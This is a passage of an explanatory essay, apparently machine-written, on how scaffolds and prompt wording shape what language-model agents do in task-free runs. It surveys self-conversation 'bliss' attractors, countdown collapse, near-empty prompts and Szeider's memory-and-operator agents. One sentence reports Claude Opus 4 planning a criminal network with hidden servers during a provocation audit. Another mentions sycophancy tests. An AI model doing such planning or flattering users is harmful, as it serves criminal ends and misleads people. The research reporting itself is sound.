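# How scaffolds and prompt wording shape what language-model agents do with free time

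## What a free-time run is and how the scaffold enters it

A free-time run is an experiment in which researchers start a language-model agent, give it no task and record what it does. The model always runs inside a system of prompts, a loop, tools, some form of memory and various limits, which turns it into an agent. Engineers call this system the scaffold, or the harness. If an agent turns to programming every time, or to writing about its own nature, that behavior may reflect the scaffold as well as the model. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two terms and uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, but many research papers use them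 interchangeably.

### How does a language model become an agent?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. In an example from *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), a model given the text "A cat is" assigns a 90% probability to "an animal" and 10% to "cute". A program samples one continuation, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text given to the model at each step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

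The system prompt is a standing text that developers usually place before everything else in the context. It can change what a model does without further training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a model that knows nothing about multiplication but can multiply after reading an instruction to add A to itself B times.

A model produces only text, so a program outside it has to carry out its actions. The system prompt lists commands, called tools, and the program detects them in the output, executes them and pastes the results into the context. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, searched the web by writing the word GOOGLE followed by a query. If the program calls the model again after each result, this loop lets the system work through many steps without a person. Long runs eventually fill the context window, so many scaffolds add persistent memory, which consists of files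 or a database where the agent saves notes that it can read after the program clears the context.

### Early agents and the removal of the task

The reason-and-act loop in most current agents goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model alternate between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that changes only the context, while an action goes to the environment and brings back an observation. For question answering, the model had only three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. People wrote a few worked examples into the prompt to show the model the format. One frequent failure was that the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

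Researchers dispute how much of ReAct's success came from the loop itself. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on sequential decision tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and attributed its performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance.

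ReAct agents stopped when they had an answer. In 2023 two public projects, Toran Bruce Richards's AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, kept agents running for much longer, but those agents were still pursuing an objective.

The same year, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents into Smallville, a simulated small town with a café, a park, shops and houses. The agents had no assignment in the usual sense, but the researchers wrote each one a one-paragraph biography covering its job and relationships. The program entered each phrase as one of the agent's first memories. John Lin, described as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family, got up, talked with his wife and son and opened the pharmacy by nine. The best-known episode is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it and another, Maria, a crush on a third,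 Klaus, but they did not script the invitations. Isabella invited people and decorated the café, Maria asked Klaus to come, and five agents turned up.

Szeider (2025) removed the objective in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running an agent in a ReAct loop and telling it in the prompt that it had no external task.

### Why no run is free of instruction

Removing the task does not remove the text. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that an agent built on a language model still needs an initial prompt to set it in motion, and the mathematics of the loop shows how far the influence of the scaffold extends beyond that prompt. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, treat a harness as three procedures, which can be called Build, Execute and Stop. At every step the run is in some state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. With the sign $\sim$ for "drawn at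 random from", one pass of the loop has three lines:

$$\text{context} = \text{Build}(\text{state})$$

$$\text{response} \sim \text{Model}(\text{context})$$

$$(\text{observation},\ \text{new state}) \sim \text{Execute}(\text{state},\ \text{response},\ \text{setting})$$

Build turns the state into a context, and the model samples a response given that context. Execute then carries out the response in the setting, collects an observation and updates the state. This repeats until Stop ends the run. The model's only role is to produce the response. In a benchmark, the setting is a task. A free-time run has no task, but it still uses Build, Execute and Stop.

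A small invented scaffold makes this concrete. Its system prompt reads: "You have no task. Do what you want. You can save notes and run code." The program then works as follows:

1. It sends the system prompt to the model and receives some text.
2. If the text contains a command to save a note or run code, the program executes it and appends the result to the context.
3. If the text contains no command, the program appends the word "continue".
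4. It calls the model again with the longer context. When the window is full, it clears the context and starts afresh with the system prompt and the saved notes.
5. After 100 calls it stops.

The scaffold affects this run in three ways. First, it supplies the initial context. Before the agent has done anything, the only description of its situation is the researcher's, and a third of that description is about notes and code. The agent is more likely to respond with something involving code after such a text than after one about poetry. Leaving the prompt blank doesn't remove this influence, because a blank prompt is also a context, and the model's training then determines what usually follows it.

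The scaffold also controls which of the agent's outputs return as inputs. Suppose the agent happens to save a note about prime numbers early in the run. After the program clears the context, the new one opens with that note, which makes more mathematics likely. With notes switched off, the same agent would start again from the system prompt and might choose any topic. The agent with notes looks like it has a lasting interest in mathematics, but it may return to the subject only because the program keeps putting the note back into its context.

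Park and colleagues give an example of how much this selection matters. They asked the agent Klaus which acquaintance it would choose to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, the agent picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour it had met most often but never really talked to. The researchers then added a memory component that periodically condenses observations into more general statements, such as that Klaus is devoted to his research. Adding this component changed the agent's apparent preference to Maria, who also does research.

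Finally, the scaffold determines which actions the model can take. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model proposes from what the harness executes. In the invented scaffold, the model can write that it will email a friend, but nothing happens because there is no email command. It also has no way to rest, because if it writes that it has finished and would like to stop, the program replies "continue". Ninety more calls of activity would therefore be weak evidence of restlessness.

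Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil offer a partial answer to the objection that "free time" is the wrong name if the scaffold has this much influence. In their account, what is up to any agent, including a cat or a person, always depends on its history, its environment and what it can do, so dependence on circumstances is not in itself an argument against agency. They still deny that current language-model agents meet their standard, because people prescribe so much of what these systems do. An experimenter can leave that question open, since a record of behaviour is informative either way if it comes with a description of the circumstances.

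### Five features that can steer a run

Scaffolds differ in many details, but five features come up in nearly every free-time run:

- The wording of the prompts can suggest a kind of activity, as when "explore" invites research and a remark about the agent's memory invites writing about memory.
- The tools set what the agent can get done, and their descriptions also tell it what sort of thing people expect to happen here.
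- Memory can turn an early choice into the theme of a whole run, or wipe it out at every context reset.
- Turn or time limits can end a run before a long project gets going, or keep it going long after the agent has run out of things to do.
- The environment offers affordances, things that it lets an agent do, so that a world made of blocks favours building and a message board favours posts.

An ablation tests whether a feature matters by removing it, leaving everything else the same and running again. Wang and colleagues did this with medical tasks, some of which required long sequences of steps in a web browser. They removed a component that gave the agent a planning tool and showed it its current plan on every turn. GPT-OSS-120B's median browser run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, while the success rate of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed no clear change on the same tasks. Someone who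 saw only the runs with the plan might have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was unusually persistent.

They also hid the tools behind a search function, so that the agent had to find a tool and then call it through a special command. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but kept calling them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. All the tools were still available, so a description of a scaffold should include how the tools are presented to the model as well as what the agent can do.

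### Model tendencies and scaffold artifacts

A model tendency is a pattern that stays with a model when the scaffold changes, while a scaffold artifact appears or disappears with a feature of the scaffold. Telling them apart takes at least two scaffolds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Models A and B each do ten free-time runs with a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and ten without one, where they can only write code as text. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent built software.

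| | With a terminal | Without a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Model B (invented) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A researcher who ran only the scaffold with the terminal would see no difference between the two models, and both would seem fond of programming. Without the terminal, A still writes software in eight runs, down from nine, a drop well within chance. B goes from nine software runs to one. If the terminal made no difference to B and its ten software runs had fallen at random among its twenty runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 900 tries. B's programming is therefore a scaffold artifact, while A's may reflect a model tendency.

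A terminal raises the share of runs that build software by 10 percentage points for A and 80 for B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Zhang and colleagues measure it with a residual for each pairing of model and harness, which is the pair's result minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. They apply it to the share of runs that end properly, but the same calculation works here. B averages 50%, runs without a terminal average 45%, and the overall average is 67.5%. If the effects of model and terminal simply added up, B without a terminal would build software in 27.5% of runs. It does so in 10%, so the residual is −17.5 points.

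More runs under the same scaffold would not have helped. Anthropic advises running several trials per task because outputs vary from run to run. That is good advice for handling random variation, but repeating runs under one scaffold doesn't show how the scaffold affects the result. A thousand runs of B with a terminal would establish very precisely that B builds software about 90% of the time when it has a terminal, but not what B does without one. A result can even be stable because the scaffold allows little else.

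Interactions of this kind do occur, but the measurements come from benchmarks, where agents have tasks and receive scores. Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in average scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. *How good is your harness?* reports a larger harness effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, where picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which a new harness raised one model's score on the same benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*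 (2026) also finds large gaps on that benchmark associated with the choice of harness, but warns against attributing everything to the harness, since agents in a terminal still need a model that can plan and write code.

Scaffolds may still matter as models become more capable. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by as much as 28 points. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before the experiment, that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

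A scaffold can affect models very differently even when scaffolds make little difference on average. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models directly and under three scaffolds on safety benchmarks, and found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet one scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls and merges the answers, worsened Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This was partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the questions, so the models were answering a different kind of question.

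None of these percentages applies directly to free time. A benchmark task gives every agent the same target whatever its scaffold, but a free-time run has no such target, so the scaffold's share could well be larger. It could also be smaller for some behaviours, if a model has a strong habit that surfaces under almost any prompt. Only free-time runs with different scaffolds can settle this, and only for the scaffolds tested. The invented numbers support the claim that A builds software with or without a terminal, but not the broader claim that it does so whenever nobody gives it a task, since both scaffolds might have shared a system prompt that mentioned "projects".

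## Agents with nothing to act on

In the simplest free-time runs, the model can only write text. It has no files, code or environment to act on, so the scaffold is little more than the opening prompt, the replies and the number of turns. Any topic must come from the model, the prompt or the replies. Researchers have used a second copy of the model or an automatic message to supply the replies, or have left them out.

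### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document that reports a developer's tests of a new model. In one test, researchers let two instances of the model talk to each other. The opening prompts were short, such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

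In 90–100% of the conversations, the two instances soon began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages made of empty space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the models to behave this way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave it only for the philosophical stage.

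The word "consciousness" occurred in all 200 transcripts, an average of about 96 times in each, and "eternal" occurred in all but one. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those came from a single conversation, so the average overstates typical use.

The set-up explains part of this. Two AI models that have just been introduced and have no task share one obvious subject, and in a typical transcript the first message proposed discussing "our experiences as AI models". When Anthropic instead had Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks, the model showed no consistent preference for any topic. But the topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, so the test could have missed a narrower interest in consciousness.

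A model can report experience without a second copy to talk to, however. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes single instances of GPT, Claude and Gemini models that produced first-person reports of experience when a prompt told them to keep attending to their own processing. In Anthropic's runs, the partner may have turned the model's attention inward. Conversations between copies can also converge without an explicit offer of freedom. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, the blogger matchaonmuffins connected two copies of Claude and started them with only "Hello there." after a shared system prompt, and their conversations settled into a few patterns that were hard to break.

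Anthropic did not report results separately for each opening prompt, so the effect of the exact wording is unknown, but it could be large. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Opus 4 for the same system card, found that simple differences in prompting could lead the model to claim it was a person or to deny being conscious.

The effect of the turn count is clearer. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language, emoji exchanges or silence. The bliss therefore mostly depended on a conversation that neither side could leave. It is less clear whether the option to leave also changed the course of the conversations, since the first seven turns of the 30-turn runs might have looked much the same.

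One explanation for why length matters is that small biases accumulate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to having an AI copy an image repeatedly, which ends in caricature. In conversation, each instance replies in the tone of the last message and slightly intensifies it. As an invented example, if spiritual language makes up 1% of the first message and its share grows by 15% of its current value every turn, it makes up 2.7% after seven turns, which a reader would hardly notice, and 66% after 30. If this explanation is right, a model with a different initial bias should end up exaggerating that bias instead.

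### How the endings changed with the model

In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners, and for several older Claude models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, which opened with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Three of the models show the range:

| | Most common topic | End state |
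|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji in 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to conclude in 55% |

All the models ran in the same scaffold, so these differences come from the models. The models also differed in style. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37, and Opus 4.5 0.2.

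The change of topic partly reflects how the conversations were labeled. Consciousness dominated 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. But the uncertainty Mythos Preview discussed was mostly about its own experience. It typically opened by asking the other instance what its experience was like, so someone else might well have labeled those conversations as being about consciousness.

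Results on the end states are also hard to compare. Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. Yet in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss state within the first half of its dialogues and stayed there, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. These results may not contradict each other, because the labels differed. In the paper, a judge model sorted the dialogues into phases, and "symbolic compression" counted as bliss along with spiritual language, while Anthropic put plain emoji exchanges in a separate category. It will stay unclear whether newer Claude models have lost the tendency until someone applies the same labels to both collections. The paper's result does suggest that the tendency isn't unique to Claude.

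Conversations between Claude models also followed a common pattern. Some opened with a small task or question that the instances had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns. The instances then either signalled that they wanted to end the exchange or drifted into loops. In one conversation, two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. One announced that it would let any further symbol be the last word, the other thanked it, and another emoji followed. The models complained that they could not conclude, which was accurate, because the program asked for a new message after every farewell. An emoji may be the shortest reply available to a model that has finished but still has to answer.

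Models also develop their own habits when they have a topic. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate controversial questions for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, using a method that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and subtracted the average for each topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the lists for its final messages fell into a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the researchers replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one, and when they repeated some of the debates.

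Their numerical test of these regions is weaker than it looks. They took the average squared distance between the endpoints of model A and those of the nearest other model, B, and divided it by the spread of A's own endpoints, $W_A$. They treated a score above one as a sign that the regions are separate. But if $W_B$ is the spread of B and $D$ the distance between the two centres, the average squared distance always equals $W_A + W_B + D^2$, so the score is

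$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A}$$

This score can't be less than one. Two regions with equal spread that overlapped completely would score two, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates and a match with Anthropic's results are better evidence. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards metacommentary, meaning remarks about the discussion itself. In Anthropic's open-ended runs, the same model's most common topic was the conversation itself, in 50% of cases. The habit appeared in both free conversation and assigned debate, which makes it a good candidate for a model tendency.

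### Ten hours and a countdown

In *Does AI Get Bored?* (September 2025), the blogger Tim Kellogg told each of about fifteen models that it had "10 hours" and nothing to do, and that it could use the time however it wanted. The only replies the models received were updates on the time left, which he measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 had a budget of 100,000 tokens, so after it had written 30,000, the next message read "7 hours and 0 minutes to go".

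Most of the models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of messages that are nearly identical or mean the same thing. DeepSeek V3 asked what the remaining time referred to and offered to set a reminder, and four simulated minutes later it did almost exactly the same thing. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, repeatedly drew clock faces in one conversation and kept offering reminders in another. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to open with deep remarks and then collapse quickly.

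Some models produced longer and more varied passages, which Kellogg tentatively calls meditation. DeepSeek R1 treated "9 hours and 36 minutes to go" as a programming exercise and spent more than five pages converting it into minutes. It later collapsed, but escaped by starting another calculation. K2 wrote a poem about the eight hours before a train leaves. Only GPT-5 had entire conversations without collapse. In one, it planned to invent a programming language, write a five-part story and practise memory exercises, and it kept to the plan as the countdown continued.

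In some of Kellogg's runs the models had no tools, and in others they could draw pictures, search the web or jump forwards and backwards in the simulated time. No variation reliably prevented collapse. The tools did seem to make the meditative passages more frequent and deeper, even though the models mostly left them unused. A tool's description can suggest ideas even to a model that never calls the tool, which may explain this effect. When models did use the tools, they often returned to the subject of the clock or the user. K2 drew clocks, and several models searched for news that the user might like to read.

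The wording of a tool's description also changed what some models did. Most models were quick to use the tool for jumping through time, so Kellogg added "Be careful!" to its description. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run, then mentioned the warning in their reasoning and avoided the tool. Claude Sonnet 4 and K2 still used it by their second or third message.

Kellogg presents two readings of his results as caricatures. The "Cyborgist" believes that something in these models may be alive and sees collapse as boredom, like that of a child who keeps asking "are we there yet?" on a long drive. The Cyborgist also sees R1's return to arithmetic as a sign of spontaneity. The "Mechanist" replies that a model only produces the most likely next token. On this view, a model without a goal naturally makes no progress, and R1 does arithmetic because its developers trained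 it to break problems into steps.

Kellogg does not choose between them, but he suspects that training for agentic work also helps a model set its own goals. R1, a version of DeepSeek V3 with additional training in reasoning, escaped collapse far more often than V3. But training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano mostly collapsed even though Kellogg believes it was trained in nearly the same way as the much larger GPT-5.

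The countdown itself plays little part in either reading. It arrived where a user's message would normally be, and developers train chat models to answer users. A person who received the text "9 hours and 30 minutes to go" from a stranger might also ask what it meant. When an almost identical message arrives later, the context already contains an earlier answer that the model can copy.

The link between text and time makes this worse. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token reply uses up 36 seconds, so a model that writes replies of that length would receive about 1,000 countdown messages, compared with about 20 for a model that writes 5,000 tokens at a time. Short, repetitive replies therefore lead to more of the messages that prompted them. Much of what the models produced was also about the clock, from K2's pictures to R1's arithmetic. None of Kellogg's variations removed the clock,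 so his results can't separate the effect of having nothing to do from the effect of repeated time updates.

Models do not always collapse when user messages have even less content. When Anthropic repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi", the model often responded with stories that ran for dozens of turns. In one, eleven animals from the land of "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The number of greetings often became part of the plot, much as the remaining time did in Kellogg's runs. In informal single tests of older models, Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 announced that it would stop responding and then replied only "[No response]". When Mythos Preview talked to a copy of itself instead of a user, it got stuck on how to say goodbye. It had no task in either set-up, so that difference comes from the scaffold.

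### Near-empty prompts without a conversation

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied models without a conversation. They left out the chat template, which normally marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and gave each model only a fragment to continue, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. They wrote 36 fragments in six styles and collected 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 models. Another model then labelled the topics.

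The model families differed widely in what they wrote about. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's texts (27.1% and 24.6%), compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least about technical subjects and the most about literature (9.1%). Religious texts made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this reflects its training data. These preferences don't measure skill. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou say it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

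They also found repetitive texts, which they called degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. By this definition, 6.8% of all texts were degenerate, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and in more than 96% of these the repetition continued until the program stopped the model. The models had no clock to watch and no partner to answer, so a language model can get stuck even when its situation doesn't resemble a boring one. This favours the Mechanist's reading of at least some of Kellogg's cases, although repeating a phrase word for word within one text is not quite the same as giving a series of similar replies.

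Even without the template, about 27% of the degenerate texts from both Qwen and GPT-OSS contained assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to". With the template, the model often responded to the fragment "Let's think step by step." as an assistant, asking what the user would like to think through, which is essentially how DeepSeek V3 responded to the countdown. The template also narrows what models write. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time in the normal chat format, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without the template, the models also described it as a mirror, a currency or a shadow.

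The effect of a minimal prompt is even clearer in a base model, which has had no chat training. In a small exploratory test, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced no structured output when given an empty or one-word prompt. Given the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", it began to write as an assistant, although much of the output just repeated that sentence.

Researchers only partly know how much the topic preferences depend on the settings. The same patterns reappeared when the researchers exchanged prompt fragments within a style, but the topics shifted across styles. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the study on the company's website, is therefore too broad in claiming that the same patterns reappeared however the prompts were varied. The researchers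 also kept temperature and top-p, two settings that control the randomness of sampling, fixed, so their results can't show whether changing them would affect the topics or the rate of repetition.

Together AI describes these texts as a glimpse of what a model has learned before alignment and prompting take over. This limits what they show about free-time runs, because agents normally run with a chat template and a system prompt. There is a suggestive overlap with Kellogg's test, which used the chat format and in which both gpt-oss models spent some of their time programming a countdown clock. The tendency to program may well come from the model, although the scaffold supplied the clock as a subject.

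### Does the drift carry over to agents with tools?

Claude Opus 4 sometimes drifted even when it had a task. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, where the model had specific tasks or roles, it reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, an auditor tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The model began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and drop-off points, and ended with the Japanese words for "one" and "emptiness" and lines about a gateless gate. Rates from 50-turn audits and 30-turn conversations aren't directly comparable, but a long exchange of text seems to be enough to start the drift even when the model has a task.

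How much a model drifts in conversation is a poor guide to how long it can do practical work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview stays on task in long programming sessions, and early testers could leave it alone with work that took many hours. Kellogg found that neither Sonnet 4 nor Opus 4.1 could reliably escape from collapse, yet both were among the most popular models for programming at the time, and he is unsure how his results apply to real use. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tools, because a programming agent also has an objective.

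One possible reason is that tools bring new information into the loop, which gives a small bias less opportunity to build on itself. When an agent runs a program, the result contains something the model did not write, such as an error message or the contents of a file. In self-conversation, every new message comes from the same model, and in the countdown test only the time changes. Tools only help if the agent uses them, though, and Kellogg's models mostly ignored theirs.

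If this is right, the topics agents choose should carry over to other scaffolds more readily than the ways their conversations end. Opus 4 turned to consciousness whether or not it could leave the conversation, and Szeider's agents, which had a memory and a person to write to, also took up philosophical questions about themselves. The endings (bliss, endless farewells and repeated offers of help) need many turns without new input, so an agent with a terminal should show them mainly when it stops using the terminal and the program keeps prompting it to continue.

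## Agents with only a memory and an operator to message

In a 2025 study, Szeider gave agents no task and only two abilities, keeping notes and writing to a person. They could not run code, open a website or change anything outside their own notes. He used six models: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model did three runs, called A, B and C, so O3-B is o3's second run. Every run lasted ten cycles. A cycle is one pass of the agent's loop, after which the scaffold starts the loop again.

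The agents built projects, ran experiments on themselves or philosophised about their own nature, and which they did depended heavily on the model. The prompt and the operator also shaped what they did. These findings support only part of the claim in Szeider's lecture slides, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), that with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model".

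### The loop, the notes and the operator

Szeider's ContReAct ("continuous reason and act") is a version of the ReAct loop that keeps running after the model writes a final response. The program feeds that response into the next cycle through a template for reflection and planning. The agent also sees its earlier messages and thoughts, so by the tenth cycle most of its context is text it wrote. Szeider later presented the architecture separately in the workshop paper *ContReAct* (2026).

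The memory is a key-value store where the agent saves text under names it chooses and can later read, list, search or delete it. If the program kept the whole history, as stated in the prompt, the agents hardly needed these notes to stay on a subject for ten cycles. They still used the memory, with averages ranging from 16 operations per run for Grok to 38.7 for Opus.

The agent contacts the operator by calling a message tool. The program then waits for the operator's reply and returns it as the result of the call. The operator can't start a conversation.

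The scaffold also warns the agent when it repeats itself. It converts each reflection into a list of numbers, as Ko and Geiping did with debate messages, and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the lists from different cycles point in the same direction. Identical directions score 100%. The agent receives a mild warning above 70% and a stronger one above 80%, but it may continue anyway. According to Szeider, the warning rarely appeared in runs of ten cycles, so it probably had little effect on his results. It could matter a lot in longer runs, because it would push agents out of the kind of loop that Kellogg's models fell into during their countdown.

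Szeider describes no such collapse in the 18 runs, although Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 could not reliably escape it in Kellogg's test. The ContReAct agents received a plan instead of a clock reading at the start of each cycle, and they could ask a person for new material. They also ran for only ten cycles, which may have been too few for a collapse to develop.

### What each phrase of the prompt could invite

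The published system prompt is under 140 words, excluding technical information about the tools. It opens with "You are an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration." This gives the agent a purpose without a task, so an agent that did nothing would be failing at what it was "designed for". According to the next sentence, the agent has "no external task" and can do what it wants. The agent could take the word "external" as a suggestion to assign itself an internal task.

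In its first cycle, O3-B set itself the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which repeats two words of the prompt exactly. The knowledge base also resembles the prompt's description of the agent's memory, where Szeider tells the agent that it maintains "a database of memories".

The prompt then describes the agent's situation, beginning with "You exist in cycles". It calls the final response of each cycle "a private note to yourself in the next cycle". An engineer might have said that the program passes the output to the next call. Szeider's wording implies that one self persists through the cycles and writes to its own future, which is close to a classic problem in philosophy. Almost at once, Opus-A planned to study the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It then applied the puzzle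 to its own identity. Some cycles later it proposed that it might have a "punctuated, cycle-based, memory-integrated" consciousness. The last two terms describe features of the scaffold that the prompt had told it about.

The prompt describes the operator as the person "who initiated and hosts this system", so an obvious first question for the agent is why this person did so. Gemini-B asked about its purpose in its first two cycles. The prompt also rules out waiting for instructions by telling the agent that "All activity must originate from you" and that it "must proactively choose what to explore". These sentences make the no-task instruction stricter than it looks, because an agent free to do what it wants could otherwise choose to do very little.

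One sentence in the prompt is an instruction not to mistake website content or operator messages for the prompt itself. The agents had no tool for visiting websites, so the sentence may be left over from another version of the scaffold. The part about operator messages means that the agents needn't obey the operator, but the operator's replies still influenced them.

The prompt ends with the pleasantry "Enjoy!", which a model may read as a sign that its response should include enjoyment. Several agents did describe feelings. Gemini-B, for example, reported a "sense of accomplishment" after settling on its principles.

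These readings are guesses about what the wording could do, because Szeider used the same prompt in every run. The wording also seems not to have been enough by itself to make an agent inquire into its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 received the same sentences about cycles, memories and enjoyment, and none of their six runs became such an inquiry.

### Three patterns in 18 runs

The table shows how many runs of each model fell into each pattern, followed by two averages per run and the model's output length limit.

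| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization | Messages to operator | Notes at the end | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 2,048 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 3,000 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 2,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 2,048 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 1,200 |
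| Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 31.7 | 4,096 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | | | |

In systematic production, the agent gives itself a project and works through it. O3-B began with the emergent behaviour of ant colonies, which no single ant plans. Computer scientists have based a search method on this behaviour, called ant colony optimization, in which simulated ants leave a chemical trail, or pheromone, on good routes and later ants tend to follow it. O3-B proposed adding a negative pheromone that marks bad routes. Its formula divides a route's attractiveness by $1 + \tau^{\gamma}$, where $\tau$ is the amount of negative pheromone on the route and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it repels. With $\gamma = 2$, three units of negative pheromone make a route ten times less attractive.

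The agent analysed a small example with two routes, connected its idea to methods for training AI systems with rewards, and wrote a Python program to test its algorithm in a simulated grid. It couldn't run the program, so it never tested the algorithm. In the last cycle it went through the code in what it called a "dry run thought-experiment", predicted that the algorithm would lead to far fewer failures, and found four bugs.

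The other projects were varied. GPT5-C built a system for managing personal knowledge, and Grok-C designed emotions as functions of the memory.

Agents in the second pattern, methodological self-inquiry, treat themselves as the subject of an experiment. After several cycles of discussion with the operator, Gemini-B wrote a description of itself and asked whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it first read the description. It called this an "exciting discovery" and designed a new test, in which it only had to predict whether its first action would involve its memory or the operator.

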